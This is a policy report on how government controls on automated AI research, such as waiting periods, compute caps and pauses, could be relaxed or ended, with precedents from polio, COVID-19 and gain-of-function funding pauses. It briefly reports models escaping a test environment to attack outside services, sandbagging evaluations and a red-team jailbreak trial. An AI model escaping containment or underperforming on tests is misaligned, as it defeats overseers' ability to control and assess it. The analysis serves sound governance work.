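# Lifting government controls on automated AI research: exit criteria, time limits and staged relaxation

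## What the controls are and what it means to lift them

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of developing better AI systems. That work consists broadly of software engineering, which produces the code that runs experiments and trains models, and research taste, the field's term for judging which experiments are worth running. A model that is good at both can help build a more capable successor, which can then help build the next one. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. During 2026 legislators, think tanks and one of the leading AI companies proposed limits on it. Anyone who drafts such a limit has to decide how it will end, but most of the proposals include little about this.

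For much of the year, it was unclear how much AI was already speeding up AI research. The think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) reviewed the evidence in August. The length of software tasks that models could finish had been doubling roughly every seven months. Given a similar five to seven days on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement and two human researchers achieved 23%. But benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in overall capabilities. By the end of November, the evidence for a speed-up was stronger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*,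 reported that Anthropic now meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

An acceleration warning is a public body's official finding that automated research is speeding up AI progress to a dangerous degree. The closest thing to a legal procedure for this is in a California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which state senator Josh Becker introduced in December 2026. According to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), the bill would let the governor's Office of Emergency Services intervene after a finding that AI is advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' ability to control their systems.

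IFP gives two reasons why speed could be dangerous in itself. Faster research brings forward risks, such as new capabilities for cyberattack, and so leaves less time to build defences. It also takes people out of the process, so fewer of them can notice that something has gone wrong. In a widely cited case from July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety research.

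If a control is meant to buy time for safety work, it has succeeded once that work is done, and it can then be lifted even if AI progress is as fast as ever.

### The controls proposed in 2026

In this report, a control is a government restriction on automated AI research, such as a pause, a waiting period or a limit on computing power. California, New York and Illinois have enacted milder frontier AI laws, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). As of early December 2026, controls on the research itself existed only as proposals, bills and company commitments.

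The waiting period is the simplest control to describe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei listed five principles for a federal law, including a speed limit on self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model, a company could not use it to enhance the capabilities of later ones. That wording does not cover safety work. Anthropic has begun its own trial with a 14-day wait. The Straits Times attributed the shorter wait to investor pressure and the race between laboratories, which are roughly Amodei's reasons for wanting a law. He estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waits 90 days alone gives up much of its lead.

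How much the wait would slow progress is disputable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. These estimates come from one forecasting model and depend heavily on its assumptions about how fast AI takes over research, but they suggest that a short wait would gain much less time than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

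Amodei called the trial an experiment and said the wait may grow, and neither news report mentions a condition for shortening or dropping it. Because Anthropic imposed the wait on itself, it can end it whenever it likes. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. According to Constantin, no safety incident prompted this delay, and Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Unlike the wait, the delay has an end date and a condition for ending, but Anthropic itself judges whether the condition is met.

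The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, offers the widest range of options in *How to pace the US frontier*. The first of its four options is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a regulator could enforce by making companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers. The group calls the pause a stopgap until rules that allow training to resume are in place, so its end depends on officials finishing those rules and doesn't require any change in the AI systems. The group adds that companies could stockpile training data during a pause, and that human engineers would go on making models cheaper to run. Anything that accumulates this way is part of what people call overhang, the computing power and ideas that build up unused during a restriction and can all come into use at once when it ends.

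The second option sets minimum shares of computing power. Companies would devote, for example, at least 70% to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. They would have to publish the safety work, with limited exceptions. The regulator would then not have to judge which research counts as safety, because a company that used this share to improve its models would pay the full cost and give its competitors the benefit. The safety share would start low, perhaps at 5%, and rise once the arrangement worked. Officials would measure AI capabilities and adjust the shares in response. Adjustable shares are promising for gradual relaxation, but the proposal doesn't specify what measurements would justify relaxing them.

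The third control is an age rule, under which only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months, could do AI research or assist with it. Nine months is three times Amodei's upper figure. The rule has an advantage when it comes to lifting controls, because the permitted models improve every month without any new decision. It also holds research back little when progress is slow, since a nine-month-old model is then nearly as good as a new one. If the danger fades, so does most of the reason to repeal the rule quickly.

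The fourth option caps the risk that each company may run, as estimated by outside assessors. It comes closest to having a built-in exit test, because a company that can show its work is safe may go faster. For all four options, the AI Futures Project says strict pacing should begin around the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. It does not say when strict pacing should end, though it expects domestic limits not to last long anyway, partly because of China.

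IFP is warier of slowing anything down. It proposes to define "pacing" as an if-then rule. Analysts first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If an activity exceeds its threshold, the government gives companies incentives to move staff and computing power into spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. The trigger is carefully defined, but the summary of the scheme gives no condition for ending the incentives, such as a lower threshold or a finding that the safety work has succeeded. Presumably they would end once the activity became safe enough to resume, but a drafter would have to add that provision.

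Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act is the one with an explicit termination condition, which ends a control altogether when met. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reported in late September that the bill would ban models that improve themselves recursively or alter their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal guardrails exist and an agency approves the activity. When Stan's report appeared, Khanna had shared a summary with CNBC, but The Next Web, which published the report, had not seen the bill.

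The government itself has to meet both halves of Khanna's condition. The bill would set up a new agency to write the safety rules and license models. If Congress underfunded that agency, or lawsuits delayed its rules for years, the ban would continue however safe the research had become. The second half is also ambiguous. An agency that approves "the activity" could be ending the ban for everyone, or licensing one company's project at a time while the ban stays in force for the rest. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) called the ban temporary, but the reported terms include no end date, so it is temporary only in the sense that somebody could end it.

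Two California bills take other approaches. Becker's would cap the share of computing power that the fastest-moving companies can spend on self-improvement and make them wait before using new models internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Officials could loosen the limits at these reviews, but the article mentions no standard for doing so. A separate bill from senator Jerry McNerney would impose a temporary pause, though the article doesn't give its length. The federal bill described in September in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) goes furthest. It would ban superintelligence permanently, so the ban would end only if a later Congress repealed it.

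Several of these controls could apply at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. Congress could then lift a federal waiting period, but a company in San Francisco would still have to wait if California had its own.

### Four events that go by the name of lifting

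People say that a government has "lifted" a restriction when quite different things have happened. It helps to keep four of them apart.

| Event | What happens to the control | What brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | It lapses on a date set in the law, under a sunset clause | Nobody renews it |
| Relaxation | It stays in force but binds less, one step at a time | Officials find that a relaxation condition is met |
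| Termination | It ends altogether | Officials find that the termination condition is met |
| Withdrawal | The government, or one state in a joint arrangement, gives it up | A political decision, whether or not any condition is met |

The practical difference is what happens when officials do nothing, for example because the legislature is deadlocked. A sunset clause then ends the control, while a termination condition like Khanna's keeps it in force. A law can contain both, but the drafter then has to specify which prevails if the date arrives before the condition is met. A legislature with enough votes can always withdraw a control, regardless of the exit rule. A good rule can at least make the withdrawal visible, so that a government that drops a control for commercial or diplomatic reasons can't present the decision as a finding that the danger is over.

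### An invented law as a running example

Suppose a public body issues an acceleration warning, and the legislature responds with a law that bars developers from using any new frontier model for AI research until 90 days after its training ends. The 90-day period is the top of Amodei's range, and no legislature has proposed these exact terms. An exit rule for this law would have to settle at least five questions.

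The first thing to decide is the condition for lifting the controls. The warning was about speed, so the obvious test is whether progress has slowed to its earlier rate, but the legislature might care more about whether safeguards have caught up. Either test can be met without the other. Progress may stay fast while monitoring becomes good enough to cope with it, or a chip shortage may slow progress for a few months while safeguards remain inadequate.

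The burden of proof can decide whether the controls are lifted, because the evidence after a year is likely to be inconclusive. The law would then stay if companies had to show that lifting the controls is safe, but end if the government had to show that the danger persists.

The law has two time limits, a 90-day wait for each model and an expiry date for the law as a whole. The end of one model's wait doesn't lift the control, because the next model still has to wait. If the law expires when a model is on day 50, that model and every other model in the queue become available for research immediately, unless the text provides otherwise, for example by letting existing waits run to their end. Someone also has to decide how often officials review the law before it expires, and Becker's quarterly interval is one candidate.

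The fourth matter is whether to remove the wait in steps. The legislature could cut it from 90 days to 60, then to 14, then to nothing, or remove it all at once. Gould and Bostock forecast that a 14-day wait causes about 2.6 days of delay for each day of waiting, and a 60-day wait about 2.1. On those numbers, cutting the last 14 days would remove slightly more delay per day than the earlier cuts, so the final step deserves at least as much care. The comparison is rough, because they modelled waits of a fixed length, not one that shrinks over time.

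Exceptions come last, and they affect how the controls can be lifted. Judging whether new models can safely do AI research requires watching them do something like it, so if the 90-day law allowed no use of them during the wait, it would block some of the evidence needed to lift the law. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from its age rule, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to game. The worry about gaming is reasonable, because much research improves both safety and capability. If companies could label most of their work as safety research, the 90-day law would stop restricting them even though no official had decided to relax it.

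## Why a warning of AI acceleration does not end by itself

The questions about the invented 90-day law would be much easier to answer if the danger that prompted it faded with time, as it does in some emergencies. In an epidemic, people who recover or are vaccinated gain some immunity, so each infected person meets fewer people who can catch the disease. If one case infects three others when nobody is immune, the outbreak starts to shrink once more than two thirds of the population are immune, because each case then causes fewer than one new case on average.

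A banking panic can end even faster. Depositors rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to, and no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States. Officials examined their books, and about a week later the sound banks began to reopen, while weak ones stayed shut to be reorganized or liquidated. Depositors queued to put their money back.

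Neither process has a counterpart in automated AI research. Once a company has trained a model that can do much of its research, waiting a year does not remove that ability, because the company still has the model, which is a file it can copy, and its staff still know how to train another.

### How the WHO ended one emergency and kept another

The comparison with epidemics is less simple than this suggests, because a virus often stays around too. The World Health Organization (WHO) ended its COVID-19 emergency on 5 May 2023 because infection had become much less dangerous for most people, although the virus was still spreading and mutating. Its committee of outside experts pointed to falling deaths, fewer hospital and intensive-care admissions, and high immunity in the population.

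An AI control could end on similar grounds, when the capability remains but safeguards are good enough to contain it. However, much of the immunity to COVID-19 came from infection, so it grew whether or not anyone planned it, and many people died. AI developers also learn from incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face, but a control exists partly to prevent such incidents, so most of the protection has to come from deliberate work.

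Polio shows how long an emergency can last when protection is patchy. The WHO declared the spread of polio an international emergency on 5 May 2014 and asked for a reassessment every three months, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*. Good vaccines had already existed for about half a century. In May 2023, the month the WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency, the polio committee unanimously recommended another extension. By then over 600 million doses of a newer oral vaccine had gone out, but WHO's *Statement of the thirty-fifth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* still noted a significant immunity gap in a few countries. Some outbreaks came from oral vaccine itself, which contains weakened live virus that can regain its strength as it spreads among people without immunity.

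The polio emergency is still in force. In August 2026 the WHO announced a further three-month extension, with wild poliovirus still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan, according to The Kabul Tribune's *WHO Extends Global Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic*. The committee met for the 46th time on 30 September, and TravelHealthPro's *Polio*, a British travel advice page, lists 21 countries and territories whose status has changed since the previous meeting. Even after the committee judges a country to be free of infection, it stays under watch for another 12 months.

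Polio may be a better guide to AI than COVID-19. Each year's newborns lack immunity, so health workers have to vaccinate them, much as developers have to test and secure each new model. The committee gave a lot of weight to deaths and hospital admissions when it considered ending the COVID-19 emergency, but for polio it has kept asking whether the virus could spread across borders. It can for as long as it circulates anywhere that vaccination is poor. A law that required an AI control until no risk remained would probably leave it in place indefinitely, as with the polio emergency.

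### Safeguards have to do the work

Waiting alone is not enough, and a formula helps to explain why. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the monthly risk of catastrophe from AI, called the hazard, as

$$\lambda = (h + k\dot{F})\,e^{-S}$$

Here $F$ is the capability of the best model, $\dot{F}$ is the speed at which it improves, and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. The term $h$ is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and $k\dot{F}$ is the danger of training stronger ones. A pause sets $\dot{F}$ to zero, which removes the danger from training, but the danger from models already in use falls only if $S$ grows.

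Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that a year of safety research, at 5% of a company's computing power, would cut the hazard to about 36% of its earlier level. If researchers learned nothing, the last month of a pause would be as dangerous as the first. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, and the assumed figure is based on the AI Futures Project's judgments about risk.

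This is why estimates of the time needed differ so much, with the longest coming from people who think the safety problem is hardest. Amodei hopes for a year or two. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose a global halt until researchers have justified confidence that they can resume safely, which might take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a similar condition and also mentions decades.

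Knowledge gained during a control can also make the control less effective. Barnett and Scher warn that better algorithms may greatly reduce the computing power needed to build dangerous AI, so a limit that is strict enough today might be too loose in three years. Commenters on *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, disagreed about this risk. One thought that researchers who can still publish freely would probably find a method that runs on modest hardware. Another estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, which a control could limit.

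### A working control hides the evidence

An acceleration warning is about the speed of AI progress, which a control reduces. If the 90-day law works, the measured pace will fall. The lower figure will show only how fast AI improves while the law is in force, though someone will cite it as proof that the emergency is over.

Health officials had the same problem in the spring of 2020. Infections fell during lockdowns while most people still had no immunity, so the low counts were a poor guide to what would happen after reopening. Officials could find out directly how many people had already had the virus by testing blood samples for antibodies.

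The pace of AI progress under a cap can be a misleading guide to what would happen if the cap were lifted. Suppose a law caps the share of computing power a company may use to make its models more capable, and the company's research share falls from 50% to 12.5%. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of research computing power, so progress drops to half its old pace. If the company's total computing power doubles over the next six months, progress under the cap recovers to about 71% of the old pace, still well below the level that caused the warning. If officials then lift the cap, the pace rises to about 141%, even before counting any improvement in the models that do the research.

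A waiting period distorts the figure in a different way, because researchers use an older AI model until the law ends and then switch to the newest one. In Gan's model, the further AI has advanced during the wait, the more research speeds up when the wait is lifted. The model covers the takeoff, the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. If AI advanced a tenth of that distance in 90 days, lifting the wait would speed up research by about 26%. If it advanced three tenths, research speed would double. The faster AI is advancing, the less the pace under the law indicates how fast research will go once the law ends.

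The most direct test available is to measure what the models can do. The results would not depend on the pace the control allows, though measurements of AI progress are noisy even in good conditions. The AI Futures Project recommends that auditors see evaluations of companies' internal models, especially of their AI research skills. Companies that want looser limits would benefit from low scores and might train their models to underperform on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The group thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving a model extra training on research tasks, to bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems search company records for signs of sandbagging.

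### What piles up during a freeze

Suppose usable computing power doubles every year, and a legislature freezes the training of new frontier models for two years. Because of this overhang, the first training run after the freeze can use four times as much computing power as the last one before it. Research would then go twice as fast under Gan's square-root rule. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* cites a higher AI Futures Project estimate, in which ten times the computing power makes the takeoff about five times faster. A fourfold increase would make it about 2.6 times faster on that estimate.

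Better algorithms would add to this. If they also halved the computing power needed for a given result each year, the first run would be worth 16 times the last one. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the everyday example of the World Wide Web, which spread so fast because computers and modems were already in homes and offices.

Computing power may grow faster or slower than a doubling each year. Gan assumes a doubling every six months, which would give 16 times the computing power after two years, even without new ideas. But growth may slow because very large data centres take years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a lead time of four to five years for Meta's planned Hyperion site and about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory. These delays might not limit growth much during a short freeze,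 since sites ordered beforehand would keep opening. Companies would also have to take some of the chips back from paying customers and lose revenue, though they could rent more. In May 2026 the world had computing power equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, most of it outside the leading AI companies, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Whether the day of release is more dangerous than the day the freeze began depends on what safety research achieved in between. Suppose that in Gan's formula the danger from models in use and the danger from training were equal when the freeze began. If research resumes at twice the speed, the danger from training doubles, and without progress in safety research the total hazard is 50% higher than before. Two years of safety research at Gan's assumed rate would more than make up for this, cutting the hazard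 to about 19% of its starting level. If safety research proceeds at less than about a fifth of that rate, the release day is more dangerous.

A higher risk per day doesn't always mean a higher total risk, because faster progress also means less time spent at each dangerous level. In a case Gan worked through, where safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff still lowered the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the early model was fairly safe to keep in use and the company then moved through the later stages faster. Pauses that began after about month 13 raised the risk, because the company then kept a much more dangerous model in use for a year. These results assume that the danger of training grows in proportion to speed. If doubling the speed more than doubles the danger, as people who worry about overhang tend to expect,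 even an early pause could raise the risk.

The effect grows with the length of the pause. Plan A would stop software progress from about 2030 while computing power kept growing, roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought calculates that if the agreement collapsed in 2033, the takeoff would be 25 times faster, and a year of progress would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the takeoff would be about 600 times faster. Banned software techniques would also accumulate, because companies could research and publish them but not use them.

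The growing stock of computing power also makes a joint pause harder to keep. Gan estimates that a rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader if it started cheating at the beginning of a pause. If it started after two years, it would need less than six months, even if both sides had complied until then. Each side therefore has less and less time to react if the other starts cheating.

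Forethought would prefer to limit chips and data centres first and let software improve slowly. Governments could add computing power later if this went badly, but would find it very hard to destroy data centres that companies had already built. However, progress through computing power is probably safer, because developers can use large models whose reasoning people can read. A drafter who keeps a control on software can still reduce the overhang problem by releasing computing power gradually.

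### If the warning was wrong

A warning could also turn out to be false, or progress could stall for reasons unrelated to the control. IFP thinks even full automation of AI research might only keep progress on its current trend. Companies might run short of data. Models might also fail to apply skills learned on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, to messier work. In such cases the control would impose burdens for little benefit and should end early.

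Officials could run a supervised trial to test whether the warning was mistaken, since slower progress under the control wouldn't show that. They could give some research teams the newest model and others a year-old one, with the same computing power, and compare their results after a few months. If the teams with the newest model were hardly faster, the warning was probably mistaken. Officials could also check the data behind the warning to see whether growth in computing power explained the speed-up without any help from automation.

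Unrestricted companies abroad are a poor comparison group. In Gan's scenario, the trailing country gets about 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so it would slow down when the leader did, regardless of what automation could achieve.

The 90-day law allows companies to go on training, so officials could detect a stall by testing whether successive models were getting better at research tasks. Under a complete pause there would be no new models to test, and officials could not tell a stall from a successful control.

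Whether a stall lasts also depends on its cause. If companies had run out of useful data, extra computing power might not help them much. But if they were short of computing power, a freeze that let the supply keep growing would remove the obstacle. Forethought thinks overhang does the most damage in this second case, because it could create a rapid takeoff that would otherwise not have happened. Before treating a plateau as permanent, officials would need to use a few closely supervised training runs to test whether much more computing power restarts progress.

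## Choosing the conditions for lifting controls

If the supervised trial confirms the warning that teams with the newest model work much faster, the 90-day law should end only when something else has changed, and the legislature has to specify what. It would have few precedents to copy. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, climate change and the ozone layer, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit terms mainly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal.

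Finke had in mind an agreement among the NATO countries and China to cap the computing power used to train an AI model. Raising the cap would relax the agreement, and raising it far enough would end it. Most of the analysis also applies to a national law.

### Four tests and seven kinds of condition

Finke judges a condition by four tests, given here from most to least important. It is accurate if it holds only when governments and developers have dealt with the risks, even with companies working hard to satisfy its wording. It preserves sovereignty if a state that changes its mind about AI has a plausible way out, because a state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. It is verifiable if nobody can reasonably dispute whether it holds. It has precedent if earlier agreements used it successfully. Finke ranks the tests this way on the assumption that governments fear advanced AI about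 as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

Finke grades seven kinds of condition in this way:

| Kind of condition | How the control ends | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All parties agree to end it | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | A date arrives and the parties don't extend it | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | One state withdraws and gives its reasons | Low | Low | High | Medium |
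| No AI-related incidents | Existing AI systems cause no serious harm for some time | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Global AI project | States set up a single, shared project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | Safety research and society's defences become good enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Later specification | A new body writes the conditions while the control is in force | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

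These ratings are one researcher's qualitative judgments, and a few are debatable. Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low in the text but medium in the table. The medium accuracy rating for an absence of incidents looks too high, since Finke doubts that a quiet period under restrictions is good evidence of what would happen without them.

Progress in preparedness is the only kind of condition that reflects the danger with high accuracy, but it is harder to verify than a date or a count of incidents. In general, the more closely a condition tracks the danger, the harder it is to verify. A date is easy to check because it has nothing to do with how dangerous AI is. The danger depends on whether safeguards would hold against models that nobody has trained yet, and the evidence on that consists of many partial results that experts can interpret differently.

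Officials could base the decision to lift controls on a test score, but companies would then train for the test. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett for AI companies to stop work together when a model proves dangerous, connects this worry to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Keeping some tests secret and replacing them often would help, though companies would then have to trust results they couldn't fully check.

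A legislature drafting the 90-day law would probably rank the tests differently than Finke does. It would give sovereignty little weight, because it can repeal its own law, and verifiability more, because companies can sue an agency over how it applied the condition.

Finke recommends starting the controls before writing the conditions for lifting them. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, subject to the member states' approval. If the states could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Individual states could also withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years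 later. Unlike the Convention, Finke's agreement would impose limits from the start.

This is sensible given how little anyone knows about adequate safeguards, but the deadline gives a lot of power to the state that worries least about AI. If it rejects every proposed condition and refuses an extension, the agreement apparently lapses. Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of the members decide if unanimity looks unlikely. Overhang could also grow a lot in five years. If usable computing power doubled every year, there would be 32 times as much after five years.

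### Pausing until a policy exists

The United States has twice halted a field of research until officials wrote rules for it. Gain-of-function research alters viruses and other pathogens, which can make them more transmissible or deadly, partly to learn what might evolve naturally. The first halt followed safety breaches with anthrax and avian flu at federal laboratories (Steenhuysen, 2017, *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*).

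On 17 October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. This cut off money for 21 studies, according to Discover magazine. In a statement quoted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, said the pause would last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" led to a new policy, a condition that had no deadline.

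The funding pause on gain-of-function research lasted three years and two months. On 19 December 2017 the health department issued a framework for reviewing such projects before funding them, and NIH lifted the pause the same day (*Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017). The existence of a framework was an easy condition to verify, but a less accurate sign that the concerns behind the pause had been resolved. Some experts told CIDRAP that the framework left key questions open, such as how to publish the findings responsibly (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*).

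Lifting the pause did not immediately restart the research. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, lists only four projects reviewed under the framework. Two had won grants in 2013 but lost the funding for this work during the pause. Reviewers approved them with changes, and that funding resumed in 2019, more than a year after the pause ended. The reviewers rejected the riskiest parts of the other two.

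On 5 May 2025, the day before a new oversight policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order also called for suspending funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at least until the revised or replacement policy was complete. The deadline was 2 September 2025, but the replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

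Even then the suspension did not end. The new policy that researchers had been waiting for turned the pause into a ban on federal funding for research that meets its definition of dangerous. It keeps potentially dangerous projects suspended until agencies have also issued guidance and set up an independent review body.

The review body was due within 90 days, by 18 October. One part of the policy required the guidance within 120 days, by 17 November, and another within 180 days, by 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses 120 days. ASPR still promises details of the review body "at a later date" on an undated page, and NIH lists the flagged research as paused on its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, also undated. If both pages are current, the government has missed the October deadline and probably the November one.

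About 40 pathogen research projects that officials suspended in 2025 remain on hold, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Roughly half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, told the reporters that the policy could prove too lax or too strict.

Khanna's planned AI ban could drag on in the same way, because it waits for officials to write rules. A deadline didn't help much in the gain-of-function case, because officials faced no consequences for missing it while researchers went on waiting. Under Finke's plan, delay would tend to end the control instead. A drafter who considers early release the worse mistake could keep the control in force by default, but should then set a minimum standard for the policy and say what happens to existing projects if the policy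 is late.

### What the conditions could measure

Eventually, someone has to write conditions about AI itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists conditions for ending its proposed halt: an alignment research field with a years-long record of success, an established consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds cautiously. Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. The proposal leaves the details open, and each item on its list is hard to define precisely.

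Expert consensus is a commonly suggested condition for lifting controls. Governments could appoint a council and relax the controls when it approves, but what the council assesses depends on the question it is asked. In Finke's broadest version, the council estimates the probability of a catastrophe such as human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. The agreement should end when the two estimates are close. Finke's wording reverses this and would end the agreement if the risk were substantially lower with it in place. This is presumably a slip, but people drafting a statute could easily make the same mistake.

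A narrower condition for lifting controls is that researchers have solved a list of problems that governments drew up in advance, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. One candidate is AI with provable guarantees, for which researchers would extract the algorithms inside a model and prove that they meet safety requirements. The campaign group PauseAI would let development resume when provably safe AI becomes possible. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* argues that stating the conditions clearly helps to prevent a pause that lasts too long. Clear conditions only help if they are achievable, and Finke notes that many AI developers treat provable safety as intractable.

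The easiest way to manipulate a council's decision is to influence who sits on it. A mistaken consensus might also go unnoticed until after the controls had ended. A years-long record of solving alignment problems is harder to fake, but the proposal based on such a record also includes a prediction that the hardest problems will appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If so, success with weaker models would be limited evidence about the models that could be built once the controls were lifted.

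Robustness to misuse is easier to measure. Officials could pay testers to spend a fixed amount of time trying to get harmful answers out of a model, and require that they fail. In a 2025 trial that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a protected model, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A company could pass a test like the private one by hiring too few testers or making the model refuse almost everything, so the rule would need an open challenge and a minimum level of usefulness. Even a model that passed might be unsafe for automated research, where the worry is less about malicious users than about what the model does by itself.

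Interpretability research, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, is more directly relevant to that worry. Finke suggests requiring a capable model whose outputs researchers can explain with a complete set of understandable features, meaning the concepts that make up its computation. There is no agreed test for this. One possible test is for outside researchers to use the features to predict what the model will do in unfamiliar situations. Wrong predictions would reveal a bad explanation, whereas a plausible explanation written afterwards could fit almost any behaviour. The researchers would have to test the model the company wants to use, because otherwise the company could submit one that is easier to explain.

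Counting incidents requires no new science. The AI Risk Repository, a public database, recorded 370 in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. But companies could avoid reporting incidents, and Finke points out that someone who wanted to keep the controls could cause one deliberately. It is also often debatable whether an AI system, its user or its maker was responsible. The count is more useful for stopping a relaxation than for justifying one, because an incident like the July attack on Hugging Face shows that safeguards failed, while a year with few incidents may only show that the controls are working.

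A jointly run AI project would reduce the race between companies, which is one reason they cut corners on safety. The project's existence would be easy to check, but governments could set one up in name only while their best researchers worked elsewhere. If the condition required a particular country to join, that country could keep everyone else under the controls by staying out. Finke assumes that the limits would still apply to anyone outside the project, so the result would be closer to a licence than to an end of controls. The project would still need its own rules for when to speed up.

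A company could also be allowed to resume once it fixes a specific problem. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a company whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops developing and deploying it, and other companies pause work on similar models. The first company contains the model, finds out why it failed, makes it safer and adds controls. It resumes after reaching a safety threshold, which might mean passing harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. They leave the thresholds for pausing and resuming to later research, and expect that whoever decides on resumption will need discretion.

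Company policies have similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Meta 50% for its policy of halting development until it has sufficient controls. The evaluation credited Meta with a clear commitment and a four-step process, but faulted the lack of detail on how development stops and when the company would withdraw a model already in use. One of the four steps is updating the framework itself, so Meta could conceivably resume development by changing its rules.

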